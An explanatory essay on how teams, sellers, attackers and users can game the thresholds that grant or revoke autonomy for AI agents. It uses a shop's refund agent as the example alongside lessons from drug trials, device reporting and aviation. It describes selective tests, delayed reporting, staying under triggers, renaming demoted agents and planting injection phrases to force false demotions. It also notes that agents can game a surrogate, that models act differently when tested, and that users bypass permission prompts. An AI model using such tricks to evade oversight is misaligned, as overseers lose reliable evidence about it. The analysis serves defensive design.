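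A drifting average usually calls for a review. When the dispute rate passes 2%, the most likely causes are chance, a courier's delays or a change in the mix of orders. Suspending the agent would seldom be worthwhile for $50 refunds. The alarm should go to a named person, with a deadline for checking a random sample of the agent's recent refunds.

An automatic trigger is more reliable if it responds only to an extreme jump. Suppose a good agent draws disputes on 1% of its 200 weekly refunds, a bad one on 4.5%, and an agent goes bad about once in seven years. If the shop acts on five or more disputes in a week, about 5% of its alarms are real. If it acts only on nine or more, about 88% are real, and a good agent sets off the trigger by chance about once in 90 years. However, the higher threshold catches only 55% of bad agents in their first week. The shop can therefore start a review at five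 disputes and, at nine, go back to having an employee approve every refund until the review ends.

The 88% is too high if disputes cluster, because a single bank failure could produce nine in an afternoon. Before demoting the agent, the software can check whether disputes also rose in the comparison group of refunds that employees handle. If they did, it can send the alarm to the reviewer while the agent keeps working.

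## How each threshold is gamed

An automatic trigger depends on nobody trying to change the counts. But the team that runs the shop's refund agent gets credit when the agent is promoted and has hours of extra approvals to do when it is demoted. A competitor or a fraudster may want it demoted. Drug companies have similar motives and more influence over the tests their products must pass.

### A favourable test

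Trials first showed that one class of hormone-blocking drugs for prostate cancer helped men whose cancer had worsened after chemotherapy. In one trial, patients on such a drug lived a median of 15.8 months, compared with 11.2 on placebo. Researchers then tested the class in men at earlier stages of the disease. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 trials that led to approvals and argues that the trials' design probably exaggerated the benefit of starting early.

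Some of the comparisons were weak. Two trials gave the comparison group a placebo when chemotherapy was the standard treatment, although about a third of these men were in pain. Many patients in the comparison groups also never got the new type of drug after their cancer worsened. In the seven trials with exact figures, 14% to 71% had not received it by publication. Such trials partly compare early treatment with no treatment, but the useful comparison is between early and late treatment.

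The patients were also unusually healthy. Half of the trials excluded men too ill to do light work. In one trial, 4% of patients had a history of heart failure, compared with 17% of 90,000 men receiving similar treatment in ordinary practice. Five of the 16 trials used only a surrogate, such as the time until the cancer spread, as their main measure.

The review is not systematic, and it doesn't deny that the drugs work. A weak comparison also doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that 60 of 453 cancer drug trials in China (13%) used a comparison treatment worse than the one guidelines recommended. Among trials with published results, all 12 with weak comparisons succeeded, as did 78 of the other 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

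A company selling a refund agent can make it look more accurate by choosing which workers to compare it with. Suppose the shop's trained employees get 1% of refunds wrong, temporary workers get 6% wrong, and the agent gets 4.5% wrong. The agent makes a quarter fewer mistakes than the temporary workers but 4.5 times as many as the trained employees. The seller can also test the agent only on customers who write clearly and attach a receipt.

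A badly chosen surrogate can even reward harm. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes a trial in which drugs given after a heart attack reduced irregular heartbeats but increased sudden deaths. If the shop promoted its agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent could earn promotion by refunding everyone who asked, including fraudsters.

The shop can prevent much of this by choosing the measure, the comparison and the mix of customers itself before seeing any results. That takes staff time, and the seller may reasonably object that the shop has chosen badly. A short trial on the shop's own refunds, with some randomly assigned to employees, would settle most of these disputes.

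### Adding easy cases

A team can also get an agent promoted without improving it. Suppose the agent handles 100 refunds a week for lost parcels, which are easy because the tracking record usually settles them, and 100 for damaged goods, which require judgement. It gets 1% of the first kind wrong and 5% of the second, so its overall error rate is 3%, above the promotion limit of 2%. If the team takes over enough lost-parcel refunds from another department, the overall rate falls below the limit, even though the agent still makes errors at the same rate on each kind of refund.

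| Lost parcels per week | Damaged goods per week | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 7 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 100 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 100 | 10 | 1.7% |

With 200 extra easy refunds a week, the agent meets the limit, although it still gets one damage claim in twenty wrong. If the other department takes its refunds back after the promotion, the error rate returns to 3%. The same thing can happen without anyone intending it, for instance if a courier loses a lorry-load of parcels in the month before the decision.

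A score that combines several qualities can hide a large weakness in one of them. Under the AWS scheme, accuracy counts for a quarter of the total, and an agent needs 96 points to enter the top tier. Suppose an agent got all 30 easy actions right in its latest 50, but got eight of the 20 hard ones wrong. Its accuracy is 84%, and with perfect marks for everything else it scores exactly 96. The minimum safety score wouldn't stop the promotion if the mistakes broke no safety rule.

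One remedy is a stratified score, which reports each kind of case separately and requires the agent to pass on all of them. The agent above would fail on damaged goods however many lost parcels it handled. But each kind of case needs its own sample. If the shop audited 500 refunds of each of five kinds, the work would take about 83 hours and cost $1,750, instead of $350 for a single audit of 500. A good agent that passes each audit 93% of the time would also fail at least one of the five about 30% of the time.

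It takes less work to weight the results by the mix of cases the agent will face after promotion. If half of those will be damage claims, the weighted error rate is 3% whatever cases the team adds. The shop still has to sample enough hard cases, and someone outside the team has to sort the cases before the agent starts work. Otherwise the team could label its failures as unusual cases and leave them out.

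### Choosing the week and the reviewers

An agent that gets 4.5% of refunds wrong has about a 5% chance of making four or fewer mistakes in a week of 200 refunds, which would meet the 2% limit. If its team can submit the best of 13 weeks, its chance of passing rises to about 50%. The manager can prevent this by choosing the week before it begins, although a team that has just fixed a real fault then has to wait for its new record to count.

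Reviewers can affect the result without changing the agent. Employees who approve refunds benefit when the agent is promoted, because they no longer have to check its work. They can make promotion more likely without conspiring, just by not looking for small mistakes. A team could also satisfy Weber and Taneja's improvement condition by reviewing very strictly at first and leniently later.

Planting drafts with known errors would expose this kind of leniency, and planted complaints can also test the agent. AWS checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order, because the wording of a correct answer varies. It keeps the results out of its ordinary performance figures. Reading 100 planted drafts would take employees a little over three hours. Someone outside the team also has to write them, make them look ordinary and make sure the shop never pays the false refunds. The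 cases have to change regularly, because a team that knows them can prepare the agent for only those cases.

Anthropic handled this problem by having an outside safety company, Apollo Research, keep some of its tests secret. Apollo attacked auto mode's classifier and shared its successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement evidently extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

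Sellers still make some of the choices when they commission outside tests. Anthropic also commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection attacks on programming agents, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. But repeated attempts at the same attack are not independent tests, so the result is closer to none out of 72, which would be consistent with a success rate of up to 4% on new attacks. Anthropic also chose which competitor to include, and OpenAI had released a new version of its checker by the time the results came out. A buyer who can afford it should commission the test and choose which products to compare.

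Some models may behave differently when a task looks like a test, so an agent's record in ordinary work should count for more than any test result.

### Late reports

Once a company's drug is approved, the company has less reason to look for bad news about it. Makena stayed on sale through 30 months of proceedings, and more than half of confirmatory trials miss their deadlines. Companies do seem to finish most of the studies eventually. RAPS's *Study* describes research in which companies had completed the studies required or promised at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs. But delay can still benefit a company, because it can sell a disappointing drug for longer.

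Reports of harm can also be late. American manufacturers of medical devices normally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time and 13.5% late, and two-thirds of the late ones came more than six months after the company learned of the problem. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

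The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total is right only if all of the undated reports were late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those for the riskiest devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those for the least risky. The researchers could not tell why companies reported late.

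A team could avoid a trigger by delaying when it enters incidents. Suppose nine disputes in one week would return all refund decisions to employees. If the team enters three of them each week for three weeks, the software never counts nine in one week. The shop should count incidents by the day they happened and recalculate old weeks when late reports arrive. It should count a report without a date as part of the worst recent week. These rules will sometimes demote an agent for a fault the team has already fixed, which gives the team a reason to report on time.

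### When reporting costs authority

Automatic revocation can discourage people from reporting incidents. Suppose a shop's agent causes four incidents a quarter and employees report three of them. The shop then starts demoting the agent after every report. Because employees would have to take over the approvals after a demotion, they now report only one incident in four. Even if incidents doubled to eight a quarter, the shop would receive only two reports and might conclude that the new rule had made the agent safer.

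Legal liability can have the same effect on whole companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that companies may bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. It points to signs that this already happens in cyber insurance. It recommends making anonymous, voluntary reporting "the path of least resistance".

### Protected reporting in aviation

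Aviation has tried voluntary reporting for half a century. After an airliner crashed in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following April. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they distrusted the FAA, which could punish the people who reported. The FAA then brought in NASA to receive the reports (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

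From 1976, a report sent to NASA within five days protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA penalties, except in accidents, crimes and some other serious cases. NASA passed reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. For all other reports, an analyst phoned the reporter if anything was unclear, then removed every detail that could identify a person, usually aiming to finish within 72 hours. NASA returned the strip of paper with the reporter's name as proof of filing.

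The system received 16,000 reports in less than three years, or more than 5,000 a year, when its designers had expected about 2,000 a year. One warning based on these reports led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet. Immunity probably helped, but so did NASA's independence, and their effects are hard to separate.

The FAA complained that the protection had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. John Burton, the congressman who led the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that the agency was partly to blame. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. In another 40%, Burton found faults in the FAA's own equipment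 or procedures.

The two sides compromised in 1979. The protection now covered only the person who reported, and only once, and the FAA could continue its investigation and record a violation. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the present terms. The agency waives the penalty if:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
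- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The FAA may not use the report itself unless it concerns an accident or a crime, but it may act on evidence from other sources. According to the pilots' association AOPA, pilots often file specifically to get the waiver. That isn't necessarily a problem, since a report filed out of self-interest can describe a real hazard.

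The scheme protects a pilot who reports a slippery runway, but the runway can still be closed. The shop can likewise protect employees who report a fault and still restrict the agent if the fault is serious. Someone outside the team would receive the reports, remove the employee's name and keep the agent's. A report made within one working day would not count against the employee or the team unless an audit found the fault first.

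Even then, the team would lose time if the agent were demoted. The shop could pay for the extra approvals from a central budget, at about $140 a week for 200 refunds. Anonymity is harder to arrange, because everyone in a team of three can guess who wrote a report. A team may also report trivial faults to protect itself, and someone has to read all the reports.

Voluntary reports work best alongside records that don't depend on anyone volunteering information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests requiring AI developers to report incidents and inviting users to do so. In the shop, software can log every refund that exceeds the cap or is paid twice, and employees can report problems that software would miss, such as the agent talking a customer out of a valid claim.

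### Staying inside the limit

A team that knows the trigger can also keep the agent just below it. If five disputes in a week start a review, the team can send doubtful refunds to employees as soon as the fourth dispute arrives. After a quarter, the agent might have 52 disputes, twice as many as a good agent, without ever triggering a review. A second trigger based on the quarterly total would catch this, but it would add some false alarms and take months to detect a fault.

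Passing doubtful cases to a person is often what a cautious agent should do, so the shop should not forbid it. The shop can record how many cases the agent hands over and include those cases in the audit. If the number rises sharply whenever the fourth dispute arrives, the team is probably using handovers to avoid the trigger.

Attackers can be just as patient. A fraudster who knows that the agent pays refunds of up to $50 on its own might make four claims of $50 instead of one for $200. Adding up each customer's refunds would expose this, but it would also delay honest customers who have had several bad deliveries. Other attacks build up much more slowly. The EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to keep logs for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the logs may be gone before anyone recognises a gradual attack.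 Keeping them longer takes more storage and exposes more personal data if they leak.

### Causing a false alarm

A competitor might want the shop's agent to lose its authority. AWS lowers an agent's tier when software detects an injection, and one of its detectors matches known phrases. A hostile customer could send a message containing one of those phrases, and the agent might be demoted even if it ignored the message. If the shop handles 5,000 refunds a week, one message could create 167 hours of approval work. No such attack seems to be on record, but it would take almost no effort.

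The shop can reduce the danger by blocking the message, passing that customer's case to an employee, and demoting the agent only if it did what the message asked. But an agent affected in some less visible way would then keep working until it did something wrong. For a tool that can delete the customer database, the shop may prefer to accept the false alarms.

A safeguard against false passes can make false failures easier to cause. Zagarella wants software to verify that nobody has altered the chain of records on which an agent's autonomy depends. If the chain fails this check, the software must treat every result in it as a failure. An attacker then can't gain autonomy for an agent by inserting false passes, but can take autonomy away by damaging the chain. A second copy of the records on a separate system would let the operator restore the true results, but the operator would have to maintain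 and secure that system too.

Incident reports can be false too. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on reporting attacks against AI agents, and their concerns included attacks on the reporting system. This is another reason for a report to start an investigation rather than an automatic demotion, which should be reserved for acts that the shop's own software has recorded.

### Shedding a bad record

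An agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on the internet, where someone who had cheated others could open a new account. They show with a model that people can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation. But honest newcomers have to accept the same poor treatment as cheats, and they show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when new identities are easy to get.

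AWS starts every new agent in the lowest tier. For the shop, four weeks of approving every refund would cost $560 for each new version. That is tolerable if the agent's model changes once or twice a year, but if it changes every month, the agent will spend nearly all its time in the lowest tier.

Restrictions on new agents deter a team from renaming a demoted agent only if they are at least as burdensome as the restrictions on demoted agents. If a demoted agent must wait eight weeks to regain its tier but a new agent waits only four, the team can save four weeks by giving the agent a new name. The organization should therefore make new agents wait at least as long as demoted ones.

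*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on the model, lists two other remedies: charging for new identities and having people commit to keeping one. A company can impose the second on its teams by attaching the record to the team that operates the agent and listing every model, set of instructions and tool the team has used. The old version's incidents would then count against a new version until the team showed that it had fixed the causes.

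A record that follows people may make a team reluctant to try anything hard, because a team that takes on difficult work will collect more incidents than one that handles only lost parcels. It also strengthens people's motive to hide faults, so incidents they report promptly should count for less. The shop can shorten the wait for a new version by testing it on the cases that its predecessors got wrong. The auditor should vary the details of those cases, because a team could otherwise write instructions that fix only the exact originals.

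A demoted agent might also pass its work to another agent with a higher tier. AWS prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. But a single new agent can then slow down a whole group of experienced agents.

### Users who switch the checks off

Users sometimes turn a threshold off because that is easier than gaming it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. It also found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the prompts or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule that let some of these commands run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

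Each bypass of the prompts in effect grants an agent autonomy with no manager's review, no end date and often no record. An organisation with an excellent procedure for promoting agents could find many of them already working outside it. The figures don't show that a quarter of sessions were dangerous, since some users probably bypass the prompts on a spare machine or in a sealed test environment, where the agent can do little harm. Anthropic also published the figures to support its case for replacing the prompts with a classifier.

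Auto mode partly solves the problem by suspending a user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python program. Narrower rules still apply, and the broad ones return when the user changes mode. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. About 10% of its sessions since then have included at least one blocked action, so the classifier was not approving everything.

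A company can also set the mode centrally, but a blocked engineer may then run the command by hand, without the classifier checking it. It would be safer to allow a bypass that records the engineer's name and reason and ends automatically after one session. The engineer would lose a minute each time, and the company would learn which checks people avoid most often. If most bypasses involve the same harmless command, the company should change the rule that blocks it.
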